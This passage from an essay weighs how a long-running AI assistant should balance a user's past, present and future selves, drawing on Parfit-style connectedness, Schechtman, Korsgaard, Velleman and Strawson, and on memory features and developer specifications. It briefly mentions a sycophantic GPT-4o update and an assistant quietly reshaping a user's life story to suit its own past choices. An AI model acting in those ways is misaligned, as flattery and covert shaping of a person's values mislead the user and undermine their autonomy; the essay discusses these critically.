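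In Bob's case, at one step, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, showing him the theories scores −50 and doing nothing scores 10, so the test protects him. But if Bob the believer valued the theories at 1,000 instead of 100, showing them would score 175 and pass the test. Pettigrew allows a person to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but that would protect Bob only if he found the believer's values abhorrent.

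The test is stricter about who sets the weights. The person being nudged sets them, and may base them on connectedness but does not have to. An assistant would have to learn Maria's weights from what she says and chooses, and from how similar people decide, because it could not calculate them from her memories and traits. If she has not set any, it would need strong evidence that the weights she would set would lead her to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Pettigrew objects to nudging people without such evidence because it lets a government, or another actor with great power over a person's life, shape what that person values. An assistant that manages Maria's money and messages may have that kind of power.

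He also thinks a nudger should nearly always respect the person's own view of what is rational. If Maria has considered the arguments and still discounts her old age heavily, the assistant should not nudge her to save more just because it thinks her discount is irrational.

Pettigrew has single decisions in mind, such as whether to adopt a child. But an assistant influences someone through thousands of small suggestions. The earlier ones help shape the person's standards, and each new one can pass the test by those changed standards. The assistant could instead test the whole series by the standards Maria held before it began. After twenty years, though, that would let the standards she held at 30 override the ones she holds at 50.

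## A life story as the basis instead

The schemes considered so far divide a life into stages and weight each one. The philosopher Marya Schechtman starts from the life as a whole. She holds that people make themselves into one person by understanding their lives as an unfolding story, a view she calls narrative self-constitution. A period of Maria's life would then matter because of its place in that story, even if she was very different then.

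### Schechtman's change of question

In *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman (2018, first published in 1996) points out that an amnesiac and a confused adolescent mean different things when they ask "Who am I?" The amnesiac wants to know which past person they are, which Schechtman calls the reidentification question. The adolescent wants to know which beliefs, values and actions are truly their own. Schechtman calls this the characterization question and thinks philosophers have neglected it. The characterization question is closer to what Maria's assistant needs to know. The woman who saved for the land is clearly the same woman who now wants a bakery, but it is unclear whether going home is still one of the aims that make her who she is.

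Schechtman tells Marshall in the interview *The Constitution of Selves Locke and the Person Led View* that psychological continuity is basically a relation of sameness, which ensures only that a person changes gradually. Many critics think this relation is too weak to explain why people answer for their own past acts or have a special interest in their own future. Parfit was willing to revise such practices, but Schechtman thinks a narrative account can make sense of them.

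Schechtman names the features of narrative that matter to her in *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview in niin & näin. An event in a story gets its significance only from its place in the whole. Some events are turning points and others are routine, and it may take years to find out which is which, as when someone stops for coffee on the way to work and meets their future partner. Following a story also means holding several points of view at once, just as people have to take up the perspectives of their past and future selves along with their present one. She considers this last feature the most important for answering Parfit.

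The story is mostly implicit. When Schechtman sits down to write, she does not recite her biography, but she knows that she is a philosopher at a certain point in her career, and this affects what she does. She places two constraints on a self-narrative. People must be able to tell the relevant parts of it when asked, and in her book she treats the parts they cannot put into words as only partially theirs. The story must also fit the basic facts, such as where they were born and whether they have children, though people may disagree about what those facts mean. An assistant could use both constraints by asking Maria for her story and comparing her answer with its records.

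Schechtman later concluded that nobody needs a story to exist as a person. In her 2014 book *Staying Alive*, she argues that being a person means living a "person life". According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, such a life has three components: the individual's capacities, their daily activities and interactions, and the social practices and institutions that make those activities possible. Parents talk and sing to a baby long before it can tell a story. Other people's stories about someone matter too, and a review in *The Philosophers' Magazine* notes that for infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, those may be the only relevant stories.

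If Maria developed dementia, she would still be the person her assistant serves, and her family could tell it things about her life that she no longer could. Schechtman accepts that dementia reduces what she calls moral selfhood, the capacity to understand oneself as continuing over time and to answer for one's actions. Moral selfhood has degrees, as connectedness does, but for Schechtman a lower degree changes only what others may expect of Maria, and they owe her as much as before. A lower connectedness weight would make her welfare count for less.

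### One life to lead

Another reply to Parfit appeals to action instead of storytelling. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact unites a person over time, and asks what makes someone one person even at a single moment. If the two halves of a person's brain sent conflicting signals to the limbs, the body would try to do two things at once and manage neither. The halves have to work together because they share one body. People also deliberate as if they were something over and above their desires, choosing which to act on instead of waiting to see which is strongest.

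Korsgaard extends this to unity over time. Careers, friendships and even habits of exercise take years, so nobody can pursue them without treating their later self as the same agent. Maria, for example, cannot sensibly take out a ten-year loan for a bakery while regarding the woman who will repay it as somebody else. Korsgaard says that you are one person "because you have one life to lead", rather than the other way round. She concludes that the idea of a merely present self has no clear content when we think of people as agents. If so, an assistant that considers only Maria's present stage misunderstands Maria at 50, since many of her aims already extend to 60.

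Parfit could reply that this kind of unity is shallow, because groups also act as one. Korsgaard accepts that they do, and compares a person to a state, which citizens form by adopting a way to settle conflicts and plan together. She argues that a practical need can be overwhelming without being metaphysically deep. Anomaly argues that Kantian replies to Parfit like Korsgaard's fail.

Even if the reply succeeds, it does not establish equal concern. Maria's plans for the bakery give her a reason to identify with the woman who will run it at 60, but little guidance on how much to put aside for when she is 85. Also, only Maria needs to act as one agent, because the assistant does not have to live her life. The assistant is roughly in the position of a civil servant in Korsgaard's state. It needs to know how Maria settles conflicts between her aims, and has no obvious authority to settle them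 by a formula of its own.

Korsgaard would also give more weight to a belief that someone has considered and endorsed than to one they have held since childhood without examining it, because the first connects them to their past more significantly. She calls connections that come from a person's own activity "authorial". People can change drastically and keep this kind of connection, provided they bring the change about or are responsible for how they react to events. An operation that makes a coward brave need not break the connection if he has it because he sincerely wants to be braver, but it does if somebody else imposes it on him.

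### Why moments may not add up to a life

The graded target also assumes that an assistant can score each stage separately and add the results. The philosopher David Velleman rejects this assumption for welfare in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He compares a life that starts in deprivation and ends in success with one that starts in bliss and ends in misery. He thinks most people would consider the improving life better, even if every moment in one life had an equally good counterpart in the other.

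On Velleman's argument, an assistant could not capture that preference by giving later years more weight, because timing is not what matters. Suppose a politician spends years in obscurity. In one version of his life he then wins high office, and in another he wins the lottery and retires. If his welfare in three successive periods is 2, 5 and 8 in both versions, any set of weights gives the two lives the same total. Yet winning office would reward his years of struggle, while the lottery would make them unnecessary. Velleman concludes that no method of weighting or discounting moments can yield the value of a life.

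Velleman makes a similar point about misfortune. Someone who gains something from reading an encyclopaedia after a tragedy offsets part of the loss, but someone who learns from the tragedy itself also gives it a useful place in their life, which he describes as redeeming it. Ten bad years of marriage can likewise be a dead loss if the couple divorce, or the foundation of later happiness if they stay together and the marriage improves.

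Someone who defends adding up the value of moments can let the life story affect each moment's score instead of its weight. *A new well-being atomism* defends the view that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments, and holds that a good account of those moments can capture what critics say such views miss. The politician's first day in office might then score higher than his first day as a lottery winner. This would preserve the sum, but the assistant would have to know his story before it could score the day. *Narrative and Personal Good* (National Humanities Center, 2010) raises a different doubt. A better story may make a life more meaningful, but philosophers have no satisfactory account of how a life's meaningfulness differs from how good it is for the person living it.

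Velleman thinks people live from moment to moment as well as across a whole life, and that what is good for them at a moment matters separately from the story of their life. If Maria is cold and hungry at 70, that is bad for her then, even if it completes a moving story about a woman who gave everything to her bakery. An assistant that accepted his view would have to consider both how each period goes and how the periods fit together as a life, with no way to convert one kind of good into the other.

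### A convert's savings

These views differ most clearly from the graded target in the case of someone who has changed a great deal and thinks the change was the point of their life. Suppose Tobias owned a chain of betting shops at 35 and believed that customers who ruined themselves had only themselves to blame. When he was 44, one customer lost his house. Tobias was shaken, started going to church, and eventually sold the shops. At 55 he helps people stop gambling, and if anyone asks about his life, he tells them how he came to change it.

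He has saved some money and is evenly torn between spending it on a new roof for the church hall and repaying some of the families who lost the most in his shops. The table shows how he would score each use at 35 and at 55. His connectedness to himself at 35 is only 0.1.

| Use of the money | At 35 | At 55 | Graded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church roof | −3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Repaying the families | −8 | 6 | 5.2 |

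At 35 he would have disliked the roof and despised the repayments, so the graded target narrowly favours the roof. On the narrative view, his years as a bookmaker are among the most important in his life, and they count in favour of the repayments because repaying the families would make amends for what he did.

Giving those years more weight would not reconcile the two views. If the weight on Tobias at 35 rose from 0.1 to 1, the roof would score 3 and the repayments −2, so the roof's lead under the graded target would grow. The formula weights what he wanted at 35, whereas the story concerns what he did then and what he has made of it since. A period can therefore be central to someone's story without giving their aims at the time any authority.

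The views also differ before the change. When Tobias first goes to church at 44, a graded target with raw weights discounts what he would gain as a believer at 55, because he will have few psychological links to himself at that age. Korsgaard would not treat having so few links as a loss if he brought about the change himself. If a surgeon had secretly implanted the same faith, the index of connectedness might be the same, but she would consider the continuity broken.

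Many conversions fall between these cases. Tobias did not choose his customer's ruin, but he chose how to respond to it. Korsgaard mentions people who change drastically after a tragedy or trauma and leaves the problem open. An assistant would have to ask how the change came about, including whether anyone had pressured Tobias when he was most vulnerable.

### People who do not live by a story

In *Against Narrativity*, the philosopher Galen Strawson denies that people need a story. He distinguishes people he calls Diachronic, who naturally think of their present self as having existed in the past and continuing into the future, from people he calls Episodic, who do not. He is Episodic himself. He remembers falling out of a boat and knows that it happened to the same human being, but he has no sense that it happened to the self he is now.

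Strawson does not think such a life is deficient. Musicians improve through practice without having to remember the practice sessions, and he thinks people can develop morally in the same way. He gives the example of Montaigne, who had a notoriously poor memory and a great gift for friendship.

Schechtman could answer that Strawson has an implicit story, even if he never tells it. Strawson anticipates this kind of reply, and says that if thinking ahead while making coffee counts as living a narrative, the claim is true but trivial, and if it takes more than that, he does not do it. *Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that Strawson's argument depends on his report of his own experience, and that a life like the one he describes would probably be psychologically fragmented and lack integrity. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) use Elyn Saks's autobiographical account of schizophrenia to question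 whether Strawson's picture of an Episodic self is coherent.

An assistant does not have to decide who is right, because some of the people it serves will say, like Strawson, that they don't see their lives as stories. Strawson describes his practical concern for his future as normal, though at the low end, so an assistant could look after his health and income and ask what he cares about now. It would serve him badly if it treated his lack of a story as a gap to fill, since he suspects that searching for a story in one's life almost always does more harm than good.

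### False, imposed and competing stories

Someone who does tell a story may get it wrong. Strawson calls unconscious falsification of one's own past "revision". He thinks it is very common but not inevitable, and that people do not always revise in their own favour. John Dean's testimony about his conversations with President Nixon was broadly right about each man's position but wrong about what they had said, and Strawson sees no sign that pride caused the errors. Tobias may remember himself at 35 as more callous than he was, because the contrast makes his conversion more striking.

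Schechtman requires the story to fit the facts, and an assistant can check some of them. If its records show that Tobias once cancelled a customer's debt, it could remind him, but the records would not settle whether he did it out of kindness or to keep the customer. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and overlooks the need to interpret it, and so wrongly excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood. That is a good reason for an assistant to correct dates and sums of money without ignoring a person because their story is strange.

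An accurate story can also come from somebody else. Suppose a woman's family has always called her unreliable, and she now describes herself that way and can cite real missed appointments. She meets both of Schechtman's constraints, yet an assistant that kept her from ambitious plans for this reason would be enforcing her family's opinion. Mackenzie and Poltera argue that Schechtman's account obscures the difference between constituting oneself through a narrative and being autonomous. Korsgaard's distinction helps here, because the assistant could ask whether the woman has ever examined this view of herself and accepts it.

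The problem of the reference stage also arises here. At 35 Tobias would have told the story of a poor boy who built a business, and at 55 he tells the story of a man who did harm and repented. Both stories fit the facts. On Schechtman's point about perspectives, the older Tobias has some obligation to be fair to the younger one, but he is still the one telling the story. If the assistant always follows the latest version, it comes close to counting only the present stage.

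A living person's story is also unfinished. Camp argues in *Stories and Selves* that the meaning of events in a narrative depends on what they contribute to its ending. If Tobias loses his faith at 65, he may come to see his conversion as a detour, and the repayments as something he did under its influence. But he has to decide about the money before then. An assistant can at least favour choices that would make sense under several endings. Repaying the people he harmed probably passes this test more easily than the roof does, because he could value repayment without his faith.

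Narrative unity therefore does not replace w(s,t). It can give an assistant reasons, such as that one choice would finish something or make amends, while another would waste years of effort. These reasons are not numerical, and they can conflict. Maria could describe the bakery as what she had always wanted, a way to feed people as her grandmother did in the valley, or as a distraction from going home. The facts allow either story, and each supports a different use of the fund, so the narrative view explains what Maria has to decide without settling it.

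### Learning a story without writing it

Psychologists have studied life stories for decades. Dan McAdams developed an interview in which people describe key scenes, such as a high point, a low point and a turning point. Trained coders then rate the accounts for features such as redemption, in which something bad leads to something good. If different coders give an account the same ratings, and the person's account several years later gets similar ones, the ratings measure something reasonably stable.

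An assistant could learn what kind of story a person tells about their life. But even if coders agreed that Tobias tells a story of redemption, and he told one again three years later, that would not show that his story is true or that he should spend his savings on making amends.

An assistant built on a language model could ask Maria the same kinds of questions and compare her answers with years of her messages. It might then predict fairly well how she would describe her life today. Such predictions would not show that it could identify the turning points in her life, or predict how she will describe them in twenty years.

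Asking people for their life story can also change it. Strawson cites research suggesting that each conscious recall of an event alters the memory, and concludes that the more people retell their lives, the further they are likely to drift from the truth. If he is right, an assistant that invites Maria to reflect on her life every week will record her story in detail but also help to alter it.

The risk is greater when the assistant helps with the wording. Maria might say she took a bookkeeping course at 42 because she was bored. If the assistant drafts this as her first step towards the bakery, she may like the sentence and repeat it to her friends. A year later, the assistant could cite her lifelong ambition as a reason to spend the fund on ovens. The story would contain no false facts, and she could tell all of it when asked, but the assistant would have partly written the target it was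 following.

Endorsement is a weak safeguard against this. Korsgaard notes that a desire that arose in someone can become more truly their own if they reflect on it and endorse it. That seems right when Maria has thought about a suggestion and could easily have rejected it. But she will judge the sentence about her course by how well it fits the rest of her story, and after several years the assistant may have drafted much of that story. An influence incentive could make this worse, because a story in which the assistant's past choices all turned out well is easier to satisfy than one that includes regrets.

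Other people offer a better check. In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, Schechtman says that people can be accountable for their actions only if their stories make sense to those around them. Maria's sister may remember how bored Maria was at 42. The assistant can also keep a dated record of Maria's own words, separate from anything it drafted, and ask her open questions instead of suggesting a story. When it has to decide about the fund, it can show her what she said about the course at the time and let her say what it meant.

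## What a long-running personal agent could do with graded weights

An assistant can show Maria what she said at 42 about her bookkeeping course only if it has kept a dated record of her words. OpenAI built ChatGPT's memory for a different purpose, to make later conversations more relevant. It announced the feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) and has expanded it since. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* distinguishes two kinds of memory. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as helpful to remember. Users can also write custom instructions and connect other apps, whose information ChatGPT can use until they disconnect them.

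An old instruction can therefore outlast the reasons for it. Suppose Maria saved "put a tenth of my income into the land fund" at 30, then mentioned in a chat at 50 that she would never move back. The remark might change ChatGPT's picture of her without deleting the instruction. If she had connected a banking app, that permission would also last until she withdrew it.

Memory of this kind is improving but still makes many mistakes. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. ChatGPT therefore still missed users' preferences more than a quarter of the time. Long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1% over the same period.

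### What developers ask of their models

*Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" and not just to their immediate interests. It also warns against paternalism and tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about a request but should then usually do as the user wishes.

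"Appropriate weight" doesn't specify an amount. The document also says that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, such as asking for computer code without wanting to learn to write it. For someone whose values change, this doesn't specify which stage of life to use as the reference. Maria might be glad at 50 that her assistant does all her accounts, but at 70 she might wish she had learned to do them herself.

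OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should follow a chain of command, which gives some instructions from OpenAI, developers and users more authority than others. The company commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also says that the Model Spec describes the model but not the rest of the product, which includes memory and custom instructions. A rule about how long Maria's old instructions should last might therefore belong in the design of the memory feature instead of the Model Spec.

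Neither company treats the user as the only principal. Anthropic also lists itself and the businesses that build products on Claude as principals, and generally gives them more trust than it gives users. An assistant built on either company's models would serve Maria within limits that others set.

Models also depart from these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec prohibits sycophancy. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

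Both documents discuss agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Connectedness weights are useful only to an assistant that serves a person long enough for that person to change substantially. An agent that works alone for six hours on Maria's tax return must follow its instructions and avoid costly mistakes, but she will hardly change before it finishes. An assistant that serves her for thirty years may never work alone for more than a minute, yet it can move a large part of her income over that time by repeating one small payment every month.

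### Saving for retirement

Suppose Maria, at 50, has €400,000 to live on for the twenty years before she turns 70 and the twenty years after. Assume that the money earns no interest, and that doubling her spending in either period improves that period by the same amount, however much she was spending before. The best plan then divides the money between the two periods in proportion to their weights.

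| Weight on the years after 70 | Spent before 70 | Kept for after 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| 0.5 | €267,000 | €133,000 |
| 0.4 | €286,000 | €114,000 |
| 0.1 | €364,000 | €36,000 |

When Maria had to choose between a bakery and a pension, changing the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 reversed the decision. Here the same error takes about €19,000 from her later years, or less than €1,000 a year. Errors in estimating connectedness do less damage when an assistant can adjust an amount than when it has to pick one option.

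If Maria needs at least €100,000 after 70 for food and housing, any weight above a third provides it. An assistant can therefore set that sum aside without choosing between equal and moderately graded weights. Viganò's duty to preserve what any set of values requires supports the same minimum. The approaches differ over the next €100,000. The assistant would save all of it under equal weighting but spend part of it under a graded target.

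The danger is greatest when the weight is very low. An assistant that predicted Maria would develop dementia might expect few psychological links to survive and reduce the weight to 0.1. It would then keep only €36,000 for the years when she would probably need the most care. Maria might not discover this until she was too old to earn the money back. A company that gave the same formula to millions of users could leave many of them poor in old age before anyone noticed.

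An assistant avoids this danger if it counts Maria's later welfare in full, as a trustee would. She can still choose to spend more before 70.

### An old instruction that she now contradicts

Suppose continuing the payments into the land fund, compared with stopping them, scores +10 by the standards Maria had at 30, −3 by those she has now at 50, and 0 by those she will have at 70. An assistant that counts only her present standards would stop the payments. An assistant that weights all three stages equally would get +7 and continue them. With the graded target, which gives the present stage a weight of 1 and each of the others 0.4, the assistant would get +1 and also continue them.

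If Maria clearly tells the assistant to stop, the graded target gives the wrong answer, since the money is hers and nobody depends on the payments. Developers already use a simpler rule for such conflicts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, reports that a later instruction overrides an earlier one with the same authority. With this rule, the assistant doesn't have to estimate how much Maria has changed. The rule works less well for an instruction that the user meant to survive a change of mind, such as Alice's request for help with her diet.

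The approaches could differ more if Maria has only said that she would never move back. She might mean that the fund is pointless, or she might want the land for her sister. Under every approach, the assistant has a reason to ask her. Until she answers, it could put the money in an ordinary savings account, so that she can later move it to the fund or spend it.

### A commitment that nobody can undo

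Suppose a neighbour offers to sell Maria her grandmother's field in the valley. If she does not accept by Friday, a hotel company will buy it and build on it. Compared with buying the field, letting it go scores −8 by her standards at 30, +4 at 50 and −1 at 70.

Her present standards favour letting it go, while equal weights favour buying it by 5 points. If the weights on the other two stages are both 0.4, the graded target favours letting it go by 0.4 points. Raising the weight on Maria at 30 to 0.5 makes the target favour buying it by 0.4 points.

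The assistant should ask her before Friday. If it cannot reach her and she has allowed it to spend small sums, it could offer the neighbour €200 for another week. Even an assistant that serves only her present stage has a reason to do this, because she might want the field once she heard about the hotel. Doing nothing is the irreversible step here, and OpenAI says the Model Spec asks agents to minimise irreversible actions and favour reversible ones, while also finishing tasks quickly and effectively.

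Many decisions recur, so an assistant can serve different values at different times. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) proposes this for groups. In its example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends who like different food. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind, and its final score is the product of all these counts. Each friend at each check therefore counts as a separate individual, and any count near zero pulls the whole score down.

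For one person, the same idea could mean spending some holidays in the valley and others elsewhere. It can also apply to a single choice. For Maria's fund, multiplying each option's original scores at ages 30, 50 and 70 gives 80 for the land, 54 for the bakery and 200 for the pension. This method needs neither connectedness weights nor a common unit, because doubling all of one stage's scores doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. It does need a meaningful zero, because a 0 from any stage makes the product 0 and rules the option out. The comparison with friends taking turns is also imperfect, because Maria at 30 won't be there to benefit when a later choice favors her.

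### Keeping or deleting old preferences

Maria might ask the assistant to delete everything it knows about her thirties. An assistant that counts only her present stage loses little by doing so. One that also gives weight to her past stages loses its evidence of what those stages wanted and how much weight each should get. Taken literally, a graded target could even have the assistant judge the deletion partly by the standards of Maria at 30, who might have wanted it to remember her plans.

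That would be a poor reason to refuse. The records are about Maria, and if they leak, the harm falls on her present and future stages. The assistant should tell her what it will no longer be able to do, perhaps offer her a copy to keep, and then delete the records.

According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove something completely, a user may also have to check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs*, the company may also use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left that setting on.

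A connectedness index would create a new privacy risk, because it combines decades of records and may reveal more than any one of them. A sudden drop in the index could suggest a religious conversion or the start of dementia. An insurer might pay for that information, and a controlling relative might use it to argue that Maria was no longer herself.

Privacy rules also leave gaps in the data. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to. This is a sensible default, but an assistant with the same rule could plan Maria's old age without knowing about an illness she mentioned ten years earlier.

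### Designs that do not need an exact weight

An assistant can use evidence that a person has changed without letting it determine how much weight their earlier wishes get. The simplest way is to ask again when estimated connectedness drops. When the index falls far enough below its level on the day Maria gave an instruction, the assistant shows her the instruction, its date and what the assistant has done since, and asks whether to continue.

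The main drawback is that false alarms would interrupt Maria. If the assistant checks every month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, she will get about twelve in twenty years, each followed by questions about all her old instructions. A total index can also miss the change that matters. With equal weights, losing one of her ten sampled values would lower the index by only 0.02, so Maria could stop loving the valley without setting off an alarm. The assistant should therefore track the particular values and plans behind each instruction, which it can do only if it recorded her reasons when she gave the instruction.

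Expiry dates are cruder but do not depend on any estimate. Maria could agree that payments into the land fund will continue for three years and then need her confirmation. Someone who reviewed each of forty standing instructions every two years would answer twenty questions a year, and many people would soon approve them without reading. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* discusses friction by design, which means adding small obstacles to relying on AI so that people do not lose their own abilities. For example, asking Maria to say in a few words what the fund is for would make a careless yes less likely, but it would take more of her time.

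The assistant also has to know what to do if Maria does not answer. Stopping the payments into the land fund would do little harm, but stopping her health insurance could be disastrous. So each instruction needs its own fallback, which she chooses when she gives the instruction. Expiry can defeat an instruction meant to bind her later self, because she only has to wait for it to lapse. For those instructions, she could set a review date outside any likely period of temptation.

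Irreversible acts need a stricter test. Before taking one on its own initiative, the assistant could check that the act is better than the reversible alternatives at every weight in a plausible range. For Maria at 30, that range might run from 0.3 to 0.7. For Maria at 70, it should run up to 1, so that an act cannot pass only because the assistant has discounted her old age.

Spending the fund on the bakery fails this test. With weights of 0.5 on Maria at 30 and 0.4 on Maria at 70, the bakery scores 11.3 and the pension 11.0. If the weight on Maria at 70 rises to 1, the pension scores higher, at 17 to the bakery's 12.5. The assistant should therefore open the bakery only if Maria tells it to.

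Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it thinks clear rules make most sense where mistakes would be severe or where a lack of rules would invite manipulation. Both conditions can hold for irreversible acts, since a seller might try to persuade an assistant that Maria has changed. Someone still has to choose the range for the test. If it is too wide, almost nothing passes, and if it is too narrow, the result looks more certain than it is. The test also has to cover letting a deadline pass, or the assistant would protect Maria from buying the field but let the hotel company have it. Keeping options open also costs money, and someone who pays to keep every option may never have enough left to take any of them.

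Finally, the assistant can show Maria its estimate and let her correct it. She could judge the evidence more easily than from the figure of 0.5 alone if the assistant showed her that it had counted her wish to live near her family as lost, and quoted what she said at 30 and at 50. She might reply that she still wants to live near them and has only given up on their moving abroad.

ChatGPT has some of the controls this would need. OpenAI says that users can view, update and delete individual saved memories. But the visible summary does not necessarily include every memory, according to a reply in the forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* that cites OpenAI's FAQ. A person cannot correct evidence that the summary leaves out. Maria might also distort the evidence herself, by changing her answers once she sees that a lower weight on her old age would free up money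 for the bakery. The weight would then reflect what she wants now but still look like a measurement. The assistant should let her overrule the result openly, so that she doesn't need to change her answers.

### The norms of a good assistant

All these designs keep Maria's preferences, at one age or several, as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences that shift with time and context cannot serve as the target for a general-purpose assistant. They think the assistant should instead follow the norms of its role, much as a good accountant follows professional standards while working for clients with different aims. It still has to learn what Maria wants, but that is separate from learning how to help her.

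They suggest four norms. A good assistant does not assume it knows a person's preferences for certain, and avoids applying what it learned in one context to another. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It understands the person's values, which can take priority over their immediate requests, and lets those values grow without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people's values, so it may refuse to help harm them.

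Under these norms, the assistant in the bakery case should explain what Maria would have at 70, remind her why she started the fund, and leave the decision to her. It does not need to compare a 9 from one stage with a 10 from another.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already align models with norms of this kind, even if they describe the work as learning preferences. The people who rate a model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it. The proposal is therefore practical, because it can build on existing methods. But a model trained to satisfy raters in short conversations may not treat someone well over thirty years.

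The proposal's norms leave some hard questions open. The third norm allows values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but someone has to decide which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society should decide this collectively, with everyone who has a stake helping to negotiate the standards. At present, companies write most of the documents their models follow, though OpenAI says it has changed the Model Spec in response to public feedback. The second norm is also incomplete for an assistant that has to act while Maria is silent. The assistant cannot be neutral between her old and new wishes, because continuing the monthly payment favours the old ones and stopping it favours the new ones.

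A defender of the norms can answer that setting the weights of a graded target means answering the same moral questions, but less openly. That reply is persuasive when Maria can decide for herself, and the norms then need only sensible fallbacks for when she cannot be reached.

An assistant could use connectedness when applying the first norm. If it should not assume that Maria wants the same things at work and at home, it also should not assume that she wants the same things at 50 as she did at 30. A drop in connectedness would make her old instructions weaker evidence of her present wishes, but it would not show how much her younger self deserves.

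An assistant with a graded target would save less for Maria at 70 if it expected few links between her and Maria at 50. An assistant that follows the first norm would instead conclude that it knows less about what she will want at 70, so it would save as much as before, but in a form she could use for many purposes. For example, it might avoid a non-refundable place in a retirement village and keep the money in an ordinary pension, which would pay for a flat in the city just as well.

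Connectedness would have to prove more useful than elapsed time for deciding when to ask whether a person still wants an old instruction followed. Designers could test this with volunteers who gave an assistant standing instructions several years earlier. They could record how long ago each instruction was given and measure how much the person had changed since, then ask whether the person still wanted it. If measured change predicted the answers better than elapsed time did, an assistant could use it to decide when to ask. If not, a reminder every few years would work as well and require far less private information.
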